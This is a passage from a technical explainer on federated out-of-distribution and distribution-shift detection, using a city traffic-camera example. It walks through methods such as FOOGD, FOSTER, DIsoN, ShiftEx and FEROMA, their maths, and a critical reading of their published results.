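Without the filter in step 4, AUROC fell to 86.5%, below that of the softmax score, which FOSTER is meant to improve on. Yu and colleagues attribute this to noisy vectors that overlap with the client's own classes, so that the client learns to reject inputs from those classes, such as cars.

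FOSTER's gain over softmax also varied with the number of clients that trained in each round. It was 4.5 points with 20 of the 100 clients per round, but only 0.8 with 50. On DomainNet, where clients differ in image style (photographs, sketches and so on) as well as in classes, the gain was only 0.9 points (69.6% against 68.7%). The city could also see a small gain, since a bus in harbour mist and a bus in clear air may give rather different features.

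The most encouraging result for the scooter problem comes from testing a CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-100 images, which share a style with the training data but belong to other classes. FOSTER reached 89.5% on this test, compared with 86.0% for softmax.

### FOOGD: learning where familiar features lie

FOOGD trains a second network to describe the density of familiar features, meaning how common each region of feature space is. Estimating a density directly is awkward, because it has to sum to one over the whole space. Liao and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of its logarithm,

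$$g(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z),$$

which is an arrow pointing from $z$ towards more common features. Statisticians call this gradient the score and the network a score model, though it has nothing to do with the OOD scores above. For a single bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the arrow is $-(z-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so it grows longer as $z$ moves away from the mean. A long arrow therefore suggests an unfamiliar image.

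Training the score model takes these steps:

1. The client computes the features $z$ of a familiar image and adds noise, $\tilde z = z + \sigma v$, where $v$ is random and $\sigma$ now sets the noise level.
2. It trains the network to output $-v/\sigma$, which points back to where the features came from. Over many images, the best possible answer is the gradient of the log density of the noisy features.
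3. It starts from random points and moves them step by step along the arrows, with a little noise at each step. If the arrows are right, the points should end up distributed like real features. The client measures the remaining difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples, and adds it to the loss.
4. The server averages the clients' classifiers and score models as in FedAvg.

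A device computes the features of a new image, runs them through the score model and flags the image as out-of-distribution if the output vector is longer than a threshold.

FedGMM, a 2023 method, estimates the density of the data directly. According to Liao and colleagues, the clients jointly fit a mixture of bell curves to their data and flag inputs to which the mixture gives a low probability. They object that the mixture fits only roughly if the data's true distribution has a different shape, but they don't test FedGMM.

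FedGMM has one theoretical advantage, because the length of an arrow is an imperfect guide to density. Suppose a single feature separates cars, centred on −3, from buses, centred on 3, and each group has a variance of 1. Halfway between them the two pulls cancel, so the arrow has length zero even though hardly any vehicles fall there. A scooter near this point would therefore look familiar. With pooled data the region where this happens is narrow, but the way FOOGD combines clients could widen it.

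In their error bound, Liao and colleagues treat averaging the networks as if it averaged the arrows. If one camera had all the cars and another all the buses, that would give:

| Feature value | Arrow length, pooled data | Arrow length, average of the two cameras |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (typical car) | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 (almost nothing here) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (typical bus) | 0 | 3 |

The averaged arrows describe a single bell curve centred on the empty middle, so typical cars and buses would set off the alarm and a vehicle halfway between them would not. Real training probably does better. If each client took one gradient step per round, averaging would be equivalent to training step 2 on pooled data, which leads to the correct arrows. The clients in these tests made five passes over their data per round, which falls between these two cases. The good results below suggest that the problem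 was mild, but the proof doesn't explain why.

### Keeping features stable when the image changes

A detector that flags every image of a foggy street is of little use if the classifier could have labeled those images correctly. FOOGD therefore also trains the feature extractor to produce similar features for an image and a copy with an altered frequency spectrum. Forcing each pair of feature vectors to match exactly can make all features collapse to nearly the same point, so FOOGD compares the distributions of the two groups of features instead.

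They do this with Stein's identity. If $g$ is the score of a distribution and $z$ is drawn from that distribution, then for any well-behaved function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\,g(z) + f'(z)\big] = 0$$

Suppose the original features follow a standard normal distribution, so $g(z) = -z$. Taking $f(z) = z$ turns the left-hand side into $1 - \mathbb{E}[z^2]$. If the altered images have features with mean 0 and variance 4, this equals −3 instead of 0, so the altered features are too spread out. Taking $f(z) = 1$ tests whether their mean has shifted. The kernelised Stein discrepancy runs this test over a family of functions at once, and FOOGD adds it to the classification loss with a weight of 0.05. Computing the discrepancy requires the score $g$ of the original features, which the score model already supplies, but only samples of the altered features.

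### What FOOGD achieved

The main tests used ten clients, all training in every round. With LSUN-C as the unfamiliar images, adding FOOGD to FedAvg gave:

| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 35.3% | 91.4% | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.5% | 17.8% | 86.4% | 55.7% |
| 5.0 | 97.8% | 12.0% | 84.0% | 57.7% |

On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, this is far above plain FedAvg's AUROC of 58.1%. Detection improves on CIFAR-10 but worsens on CIFAR-100 as the clients' data become more even, so unevenness alone doesn't predict how well the method will work.

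To find out which part matters, Liao and colleagues removed parts in turn. These are the CIFAR-10 results at $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Version | Accuracy on brightened images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with softmax score | 65.4% | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| Same FedAvg model, frozen, plus score model | 65.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% |
| FOOGD without its density training | 73.4% | 88.9% | 41.9% |
| FOOGD without the Stein term | 70.8% | 91.5% | 37.6% |
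| Full FOOGD | 73.7% | 91.2% | 35.3% |

Most of the gain in AUROC appears in the second row, where the classifier is unchanged. The features of an ordinary FedAvg model evidently contained plenty of information about whether an input is familiar that the softmax score didn't capture. The Stein term mostly improves accuracy on altered images, and removing it slightly raises AUROC.

The paper describes the version without density training as having no detection capability, which is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 88.9%. The Stein term can't work without a score model, so that version presumably kept one and trained it in a simpler way.

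The comparison with other methods also makes FOOGD look slightly better than it should, because the main tables score the other methods with softmax and FOOGD with arrow length. An appendix compares scoring rules on CIFAR-10 for FedRoD, a personalised method that gives each client both a general and a local final layer. At $\alpha = 0.1$, softmax gets an AUROC of 81.0% and arrow length 91.8%, but ASH, which prunes weak features before scoring, gets 89.6% without training a second network. A better scoring rule therefore closes most of the AUROC gap, though FOOGD's FPR95 is still much lower, at 33.0% against 51.1%. According to the caption, all these results are for FedRoD with FOOGD added, but the softmax figures match plain FedRoD to within 0.01 points at every $\alpha$, so the rules other than arrow length may have been tested on the weaker model.

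### Does personalisation harm detection?

Liao and colleagues conclude that personalised methods are generally worse at detection than methods with one shared model. That would matter to the city, because personalised final layers usually improve accuracy on each camera's own traffic. Their tables allow a direct check, since FedAvg and FedRoD both appear with and without FOOGD. The figures below show how many points of AUROC change when FedRoD replaces FedAvg:

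| Dataset | Without FOOGD | With FOOGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.1$ | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.5$ | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 5.0$ | +1.3 | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha = 0.1$ | +5.9 | −5.3 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −1.4 | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha = 5.0$ | −2.8 | −3.6 |
| TinyImageNet | −6.4 | −5.9 |

In tests with CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, FedRoD does better on all four additional unfamiliar image sets without FOOGD, and on three of them with it. Altogether, personalisation helps in eight of 11 comparisons without FOOGD and in five of 11 with it, so the tables don't support a general conflict.

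The remark may come from comparing whole groups of methods. The shared-model group includes two methods adapted for detection, FedLN and FedATOL, while most of the personalised methods were designed for accuracy. At $\alpha = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, FedATOL has a higher AUROC than FedRoD (86.2% against 81.0%), although it classifies only 56% of clean images correctly. This difference is better evidence about the effect of training for detection than about the effect of personalisation.

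More likely, personalisation helps the softmax score when the shared classifier is poor. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, FedAvg's accuracy is 68% and FedRoD's is 91%, and FedRoD's detection lead is largest in this setting. The lead nearly disappears when a score model replaces softmax.

### Why FOSTER's published results disagree

Liao and colleagues also reran FOSTER. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, with LSUN-C as the unfamiliar images, they got an AUROC of 77.4%, which is lower than FedRoD's 81.0%. Yu and colleagues had reported 93.3% on the same unfamiliar images. A gap of 16 points is too large to put down to random variation, since the rerun's results varied by only about one point between repetitions. The two experiments were quite different, however:

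| | Original test | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 10 |
| Training images per client | 500 | 5,000 on average |
| Classes per client | Exactly three | Dirichlet split, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
| Average over clients | Unweighted | Weighted by amount of data |
| Personalised model with softmax | 90.4% | 81.0% (FedRoD) |
| FOSTER | 93.3% | 77.4% |

More than half of the gap is unrelated to FOSTER. A personalised model with the softmax score does 9.5 points worse in the rerun than in the original test, so the rerun's setting seems harder for every method, although the rerun's baseline, FedRoD, isn't quite the same as the original one. The remaining 6.4 points arise because FOSTER beats its baseline by 2.9 points in the original test but falls 3.5 points short of FedRoD in the rerun.

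The class split probably accounts for part of this remainder. FOSTER generates features only for classes that a client lacks completely. In the original test, every client lacked seven of the ten classes and had a decent number of images from the other three. The rerun divides each class among the ten clients with a Dirichlet distribution. Under this distribution, a client at $\alpha = 0.1$ would lack about four classes and have fewer than 50 images from another two. The client has too few images to learn those two classes properly, but because it has some, FOSTER generates no examples of them for it to reject.

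At $\alpha = 0.5$ only about one client in three would lack any class, and at $\alpha = 5.0$ practically none would. FOSTER then has almost nothing to generate, and in the rerun it falls behind FedRoD at both settings. CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives some support for this explanation, since a client there lacks about 53 of the 100 classes and FOSTER beats FedRoD by 2.4 points.

This can't be the whole explanation, because four missing classes should still have helped somewhat on CIFAR-10. The rerun also fixed the weight of the rejection penalty at 0.1 in every setting, which may not suit all of them. Running both methods on both splits would settle much of the question, but neither paper does so.

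The 77.4% figure probably comes from a single rerun of FOSTER. Huang and colleagues also reported it two years after the rerun, but their figures for most of the older methods match those of Liao and colleagues to two decimal places and so appear to be copied.

### FedSDWC and a prompt-based detector

Huang and colleagues go back to the softmax score and try to improve the classifier underneath it. Their method, FedSDWC, splits an image's features into an invariant part $x_s$, such as the shape of a car, and a variant part $x_z$, such as the street behind it. Earlier methods tend to throw the variant part away. Huang and colleagues argue that the split is never clean, so some useful information about the shape ends up in the variant part, and they let that part have a weak influence on the classification. To keep the influence weak, they add noise to the variant part during training and penalise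 any change in the predicted probabilities $q$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big(q(y|x_s, x_z)\;\|\;q(y|x_s, x_z + a\epsilon)\big)$$

Here KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ sets the strength of the noise. A larger $a$ reduces the background's influence.

With ten clients on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, average AUROC over five unfamiliar image sets was 88.1% with weak influence, 85.9% with full influence and 85.4% with none. Weak influence gave the highest AUROC on four of the sets but the lowest on textures, where it trailed the other settings by up to 0.8 points.

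The paper includes FOOGD in its accuracy tables but leaves it out of its detection tables. Putting the published figures side by side gives a less favourable picture of FedSDWC:

| Test, with LSUN-C for CIFAR | FedSDWC AUROC | FedAvg + FOOGD AUROC | FedSDWC FPR95 | FedAvg + FOOGD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 88.8% | 91.2% | 32.6% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 5.0$ | 91.3% | 97.8% | 29.7% | 12.0% |
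| CIFAR-100, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 79.2% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 36.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.8% | 95.2% | 25.5% | 22.2% |

FOOGD is clearly better than FedSDWC on CIFAR-100 and on evenly spread CIFAR-10. On very unevenly spread CIFAR-10, each method is better on one of the two metrics, and the same is true for two of the four other unfamiliar image sets. Of the remaining two sets, FOOGD is better on both metrics for textures, and FedSDWC is better on both for house numbers. The results come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little.

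The evidence for FedSDWC is stronger on covariate shift. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, its accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$ was 90.4%, against 53.9% for FedAvg and 61.0% for FOOGD. But Huang and colleagues compare it only with the version of FOOGD built on FedAvg. On brightened images, FOOGD built on FedRoD reaches 92.7%, close to FedSDWC's 93.8%. FedSDWC's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rises as the data become more uneven, from 91.2% at $\alpha = 5.0$ to 94.4% at 0.1. Personalised methods show the same pattern, because each client has fewer classes to tell apart when the data are more uneven. The published FedSDWC algorithm has a single shared model, so this pattern may mean that the clients' models were tested after some local training.

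*FOCoOp* (2025) starts from a vision-language model, which classifies an image by comparing it with short text prompts. The clients learn the prompts together, with one set for the known classes and another for OOD inputs. Prompts are far smaller than a network, so the clients have much less to train and send. But the model has already been trained on a huge collection of captioned images, which probably included scooters and most of the textures used for testing. A good result therefore shows that the prompts can separate the federation's classes from other things in the model's training data, which is easier than detecting something new.

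### DIsoN: training a network for each input

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants to know whether a new scan resembles the training data, but those data belong to the company that built the model. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a network across the two sites for every new scan, on the small classification task of telling that scan apart from the training data. The network should learn to do this quickly if the scan is unusual.

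1. The company's site sets up a network with the feature extractor of the diagnostic model and a new final layer with a single output.
2. The company trains it to output 0 on the training images. Meanwhile the hospital trains a copy to output 1 on the new scan.
3. The company averages the two copies, giving its own a weight of 0.8, and returns the result to the hospital.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network has classified the scan correctly for five checks in a row and gets at least 85% of the training images right.

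The number of rounds is the OOD score, and a low number means the scan is unfamiliar. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with one plain gradient step per round, the federated training is identical to training on pooled data with several copies of the scan in each batch. A weight of 0.8 and a batch of 16 training images correspond to four copies. In their experiments, each site took many steps per round, so the equivalence was only approximate.

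A network can memorise any single image quickly, whether or not it is unusual. Random crops, rotations and similar changes slow this down, and adding them raised AUROC on skin photographs by 13.7 points. It also helps to compare the scan only with training images of the class that the diagnostic model predicts for it. In these tests the familiar images were free of artefacts, and the OOD images contained a pacemaker, a ruler or written annotations:

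| Method, AUROC | Chest X-rays, pacemakers | Skin photographs, rulers | Breast ultrasound, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 72.7% | 60.8% |
| CIDER, which trains tighter class clusters | 77.7% | 83.4% | 61.0% |
| DIsoN, all classes | 81.4% | 86.4% | 67.0% |
| DIsoN, predicted class only | 83.9% | 88.0% | 66.6% |

DIsoN leads on all three, though the ultrasound test has only 56 familiar images, so its results are imprecise. On microscope images of tissue, DIsoN had the best average AUROC for moderate changes, such as a different type of cancer (69.0%, against 64.5% for the next best method). The PALM method did slightly better than DIsoN on images from entirely different medical uses (99.4% against 98.3%).

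Wagner and colleagues report an FPR95 of 40.1% for skin photographs and 67.9% for ultrasound. These rates match 57 of the 142 familiar skin images and 38 of the 56 familiar ultrasound images, so they seem to set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and then report the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. This reverses the usual definition, so the figures can't be compared with the FPR95 values for FOSTER or FOOGD. The task is also demanding, since catching nearly every skin photograph with a ruler means sending 40% of the ordinary ones for review.

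The method takes between 40 seconds and four minutes per scan. Giving the hospital's copy more weight in the average speeds it up but worsens detection. Each round also sends the whole network in both directions. The network is a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, or roughly 45 MB, so 25 rounds would transfer more than 2 GB for a single image.

### Choosing a detector

If the city already has a classifier trained with FedAvg, the easiest option is to try a different scoring rule, then a score model on top of the frozen classifier. The second row of the FOOGD ablation shows how much this alone can achieve, and the classifier's predictions stay the same. Retraining the feature extractor with the Stein term makes sense if fog and glare also cause many misclassifications.

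FOSTER suits a federation in which clients completely lack many classes and have their own final layers. The city's cameras only partly meet the first condition. There are four classes in total, and camera A can generate examples of only buses and bicycles, a much narrower range than the seven missing classes in the CIFAR-10 test. If most cameras record all four kinds of vehicle, even in very different proportions, those cameras have no missing classes for FOSTER to generate. FOSTER does need the least computation to run, because the finished detector is an ordinary softmax score.

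FOSTER is also the only one of these methods with detailed results for 100 clients. Liao and colleagues test five to 50, and Huang and colleagues test up to 40, though only for accuracy. With several hundred cameras, each round will include only some of them, so score models from cameras with very different traffic may be harder to average than in a test where all ten clients take part every time. Before relying on FOOGD, the city could check whether typical buses get long arrows under the shared score model.

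DIsoN is too slow to check every image. At 40 seconds each, one machine would get through 2,160 images a day. It could serve as a second check on images that a fast threshold has already flagged, if the answer isn't urgent. Checking the 577 images flagged among 10,000 in the earlier example would take between six and 39 hours. The method could be reasonable for a hospital with a few dozen doubtful scans a day. A camera would also need training data to compare with. In a federation those data are spread over hundreds of devices, but Wagner and colleagues tested the method only with a single site holding all of them.

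## Detecting shift in a client's data stream and choosing a response

A detector that checks images one at a time can miss a change that affects every image slightly. Suppose light haze lowers the familiarity scores at camera B by 0.3 standard deviations. A threshold that used to flag 5% of images now flags 9%. A random hazy image scores below a random clear one only 58% of the time, so a single low score is weak evidence of haze.

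The average score is much stronger evidence than a single score, because random differences between images partly cancel out. The average of 100 independent scores typically varies by 0.1 standard deviations, so a drop of 0.3 is three times its normal variation. With 400 scores, the same drop is six times the normal variation. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so keeping about one image every ten seconds would work better.

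An average score can still miss a shift when changes cancel out. If haze lowers the scores of distant vehicles while wet tarmac raises those of near ones, the average may not move. Comparing the whole distribution of features in two windows avoids this problem.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which FOOGD uses to check its score model, can also compare two windows of images. It needs a similarity function, or kernel, $k(x,y)$. The usual choice equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, let $\bar{k}(P,Q)$ be the average similarity between a random input from $P$ and a random input from $Q$. Then

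$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two distributions. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel to zero.

Values in the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} are 0, 1, 2 or 3 apart. With the kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, these distances correspond to similarities of 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011.

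1. Within {0, 1}, the four pairs average (1 + 0.607 + 0.607 + 1)/4 = 0.803.
2. Within {2, 3}, the distances are the same, so the average is also 0.803.
3. Between the samples, the four pairs average (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222.
4. The squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222, or about 1.16.

This calculation includes each value's similarity to itself, which biases the result upward. Leaving out these self-comparisons gives 0.77, so a threshold computed for one version doesn't work for the other.

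MMD also detects changes that don't change the mean. The samples {−2, 2} and {0, 0} both have mean 0, but their squared MMD is 1.23.

On a camera, $x$ and $y$ are feature vectors with hundreds of numbers each, but the calculation is the same and requires no labels. The same network has to compute the features for both windows, because installing a new model in between can change the features even when the street looks the same.

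### From a distance to an alarm

Two windows from an unchanged street never match exactly, so their MMD will be above zero. The camera therefore needs the MMD's null distribution, which describes how large the MMD gets by chance when the street hasn't changed.

One way to find out is to shuffle the data. If all four values in the example came from one distribution, any other way of splitting them into two pairs would have been equally likely. There are three splits:

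| Split | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 1.16 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.57 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.22 |

The observed split gives the largest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so 1.16 is no evidence of a shift. With four values in each sample there are 35 splits, and the observed one would give the largest value by chance about 3% of the time. A camera with hundreds of images per window could try 1,000 random splits and raise an alarm if the observed MMD is among the top ten. Shuffling correlated frames from continuous video would make the null distribution too narrow, so the camera would raise too many alarms.

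Bhope and colleagues set a fixed threshold in advance for their system, ShiftEx. During an initial phase without shift, they repeatedly resample the clients' features, compute the MMD, and derive the threshold from the results. A fixed threshold takes little computation to apply, but the initial phase has to cover the normal variation in the data. A threshold based on data from summer afternoons would probably trigger a false alarm at dusk.

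The camera also needs a window length. Suppose it keeps one image every ten seconds, tests the average score after each window and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm per test. For haze that lowers scores by 0.3 standard deviations:

| Images per window | Time to fill | Chance of detection per window | Average delay | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 minutes | 20% | 20 minutes | 3.5 |
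| 100 | 17 minutes | 75% | 22 minutes | 0.9 |
| 400 | 67 minutes | over 99.9% | 67 minutes | 0.2 |

The shortest window hardly reduces the delay, because it usually takes several attempts to detect the haze, and it causes four times as many false alarms as the middle window. Shorter windows would work better for thick fog, since even 25 images would be enough to detect it.

A federation of 300 cameras with the longest window would still get about 65 false alarms a day. The server can reduce these by acting only when many cameras raise an alarm in the same window. About three cameras raise an alarm by chance in each window, and ten or more do so in about one window in 1,000. Fog would set off far more than ten, but a dirty lens affects only one camera, so this rule would miss it.

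The choice of reference window also affects which shifts a client detects. ShiftEx compares each window with the one before. If fog arrives suddenly, the camera raises one alarm, then compares fog with fog and detects no further shift. If the fog thickens slowly, each step may be too small to raise any alarm. A fixed reference from July would detect slow changes and keep the alarm on while the fog lasts, but it would also raise an alarm at every change of season. Keeping both references seems sensible.

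### Keeping a pool of models

An alarm at camera B is more useful if the federation already has a model that works in fog. FedDrift (Jothimurugesan and colleagues, 2023) was an early system for clients whose data change at different times. It maintains several models and groups clients by each model's loss on their data. Computing these losses requires labels, and each loss reduces all of a client's data to one number. Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) argue in *FLUX* that very different clients can therefore have similar losses. For example, a model might misread 10% of vehicles at one camera because of fog and 10% at another because of darkness.

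ShiftEx compares the data themselves, and keeps a separate model, called an expert, for each kind of input it has met:

1. In each time window, a client computes the features of its images and the proportions of its classes. It measures how far both have moved since the previous window.
2. It sends the server its aggregated features, its class proportions and the two measurements.
3. The server picks out the clients that exceed either threshold and groups those with similar features.
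4. It compares each group's average features with a stored average for each expert. If one is close enough, the group takes over that expert and trains it further.
5. If none is close enough, the server copies the initial model and the group trains it as a new expert. Clients in very small groups train on their own.
6. The server merges experts whose parameters have become nearly identical.

For the class proportions, ShiftEx uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

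$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The divergence ranges from 0, when the class proportions are identical, to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when they have no class in common. If buses go from 10% to 60% of traffic and the other classes shrink proportionally, the divergence is 0.15.

Bhope and colleagues tested ShiftEx with 200 simulated clients, or 50 for satellite photographs, and changed the data of half the clients in each window. The satellite photographs are the most realistic test, because the differences come from real places and dates. The table gives the best accuracy after each shift and the number of training rounds needed to regain 95% of the accuracy before it:

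| Shift | ShiftEx accuracy | ShiftEx recovery | FedDrift accuracy | FedDrift recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66.7% | 13 rounds | 64.3% | 15 rounds |
| Second | 66.2% | 19 rounds | 62.3% | over 51 |
| Third | 65.8% | 6 rounds | 59.5% | over 51 |
| Fourth | 66.1% | 4 rounds | 54.1% | over 51 |

ShiftEx and FedDrift start out close, but ShiftEx's lead grows as shifts accumulate. This also happens on handwritten characters, where the two tie at 62.7% after the first shift and ShiftEx leads 66.4% to 60.5% after the fifth. On corrupted versions of small photographs, ShiftEx finishes at 59.9% and FedDrift at 51.4%. Reusing old experts probably explains much of ShiftEx's growing lead.

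These tests compare whole systems by accuracy, recovery time and overhead. They don't measure how often an MMD alarm is correct, so they are poor evidence about the detector. Step 4 may also lose information. MMD can compare whole distributions, but the server stores only an average for each expert, and two groups with very different spreads can have the same average.

The city's main obstacle is that ShiftEx needs labelled data in every window, both to compute the class proportions and to train, and the cameras have no labels in November. Camera B could still compute the MMD and switch to an existing expert, but it couldn't help train a new one. The switch would work only if enough cameras with misty images had trained their own expert during the summer.

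### Matching clients by a short description of their data

FLUX also groups clients and trains one model per group, but is designed to let a new client without labels find the right group. During training, each client passes its images through a shared network, compresses the features to ten numbers per image, and records the average and spread of each number across its images. It does this for all its images together and separately for each class, so a client with four classes produces 5 × 20 = 100 numbers. The server clusters these descriptions and works out the number of clusters from the data.

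A new client can compute only the 20 numbers that describe its images as a whole, because the rest require labels. It gets the model of the cluster whose average description is nearest to its own.

Fenoglio and colleagues tested FLUX on clients whose cluster it had to infer. On MNIST (handwritten digits), FLUX reached 94.0%, against 86.1% for the best of the other methods. On chest X-rays, its AUROC for diagnosing disease was 78.6%, against 64.0% for the next-best method. On CIFAR-10, every method did badly, and FLUX led by only about two points (38.7% against 36.6%).

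In the same tests, FedDrift's performance depended heavily on assigning clients to the correct cluster. It reached 91.1% on MNIST, close to FLUX's 92.5%, when the evaluation supplied each client's cluster, but only 65.1% when it didn't. FedDrift also took over 300 times as long to train as FLUX, and Fenoglio and colleagues couldn't run it with 100 clients, so it is a doubtful choice for several hundred cameras.

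FLUX forms its clusters once, so it doesn't follow clients that change during training. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping Under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, extend the idea with a system called FEROMA, in which clients send a fresh description, or profile, in every round. The server has no fixed clusters. It compares client $k$'s new profile $d_t^{(k)}$ with every profile $d_{t-1}^{(j)}$ from the previous round and turns the distances $D$ into weights:

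$$w^{(k,j)} = \frac{e^{-D(d_t^{(k)},\,d_{t-1}^{(j)})}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-D(d_t^{(k)},\,d_{t-1}^{(j')})}}$$

It discards weights below a threshold $\tau$, rescales the rest to add up to one, and uses them to average the previous round's models. The client starts its local training from the averaged model.

Suppose camera B sends a foggy profile. In the previous round, the harbour's profile was at a distance of 1 from it, another misty camera's at 1.2 and camera B's own clear-weather profile at 4. The corresponding weights are 0.54, 0.44 and 0.03. With $\tau = 0.1$, camera B's old model is excluded, and the new one is 55% harbour and 45% the other misty camera. The threshold has to suit the size of the federation, because 300 equally similar cameras would each get a weight of only 0.003 and all be excluded at this threshold.

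The three systems ask for the following:

| System | Computed on the device | Sent to the server, besides model updates | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftEx | Features, class proportions and their change since the last window | Aggregated features, class proportions and two change measurements | Class proportions and training, but not MMD |
| FLUX | Average and spread of compressed features, overall and per class | These numbers, for one round of clustering | Per-class numbers and training, but not choosing a model for a new client |
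| FEROMA | A similar summary with random noise added | The noisy summary, every round | Same as FLUX |

The noise in FEROMA's profiles is there to protect privacy, since summaries of features can leak information about the images behind them.

Li and colleagues changed each client's data every four rounds, every two rounds or every round, and averaged the results over several kinds and strengths of shift:

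| Dataset | FedAvg | FedDrift | Best earlier method | FEROMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.8% | 57.0% | 76.6% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.0% | 29.2% | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.2% | 20.2% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 59.1% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Everyday objects in four styles (Office-Home) | 41.0% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 42.4% |

FEROMA is far ahead on the first three datasets, which have artificial shifts, and practically tied with FedDrift on the last two, which keep their natural differences. The main comparison leaves out FLUX and ShiftEx, so it doesn't show whether matching profiles every round works better than occasionally rerunning FLUX's clustering.

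After training, FEROMA gives an unlabelled client the model with the nearest profile from the final round. If that round is on a clear day, the models for fog are no longer available. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest saving some earlier models, much as ShiftEx keeps its experts. FLUX and FEROMA also return the nearest model however far away it is. Unless the city sets a maximum distance, a camera in fog unlike anything in training would still get a model, with no warning.

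### Detecting a new task from entropy

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning*, use a simpler signal to detect that a client has started to receive a new set of classes. In each training round, the client runs its current images through the shared model and averages the entropy of the predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

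where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$. Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. A rise of at least 0.9 since the previous round counts as a new task. The test itself needs no labels, though learning the new classes afterwards does.

Dong and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes and ran each setting 100 times. The detector found the third, fourth and fifth tasks in every run, and also the second if each client had at least three of the 20 classes. With two classes per client it found the second task in 79% of runs, and with one class in 17%. When clients moved on to new tasks at different times, these rates fell to 61% and 11%. Clients with so few classes had trained a poor model on the first task, so entropy was already high and could not rise much further.

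The detection rates are less impressive than they look because Dong and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 by studying entropy on CIFAR-100 and then tested it on the same dataset. They report that changes within a task are generally smaller than 0.9 but give no false-alarm rate.

The threshold wouldn't transfer easily to the cameras either. Entropy can't exceed 1.39 with four classes or 0.69 with two, so a two-class model would never raise an alarm. The detector also relies on a client's data changing all at once. If scooters make up 1% of the traffic, they can raise the average entropy by at most 0.014.

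### A new labelling rule can leave no trace in the images

None of these unlabelled signals can detect a concept shift that leaves $p(x)$ unchanged. Take a classifier with two classes, car and truck, on a road with three kinds of vehicle. The city then decides that pickups count as trucks:

| Vehicle | Share before and after | Correct label before | Correct label after | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
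| Hatchback | 60% | Car | Car | Car |
| Pickup | 20% | Car | Truck | Car |
| Lorry | 20% | Truck | Truck | Truck |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, but the distribution of the images stays the same. The model hasn't changed either, so the distributions of its features, probabilities and entropy also stay the same. Any alarm computed from them goes off as often as before. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, its chance of detecting the new rule is also 1%, however many images the camera collects. The model still labels 20% of the images as trucks, although the true share has doubled to 40%.

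Fenoglio et al. and Li et al. both state this limit for their own systems. Li et al. add that a small labelled set at the new client considerably improves the choice of model. A few labels are often enough to find an error. If 20 vehicles are sampled at random from the road above and labelled, there is a 99% chance that at least one is a pickup, which would reveal the error. If pickups made up only 2% of traffic, the same chance would require about 230 labels.

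Forsman and Jakobson (2026), in *Detection and Adaptation of Staggered Concept Drift in Federated Online Learning*, tested nine detectors that receive the correct label after every prediction and use a rise in errors to detect shift. They ran 15 clients on Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, using artificial data with two classes. In one test, the two labels swapped 45 times, and five detectors caught every swap after 12 to 14 batches of data, without a false alarm. When the swaps were gradual, the same five still caught them all, but took 92 to 103 batches.

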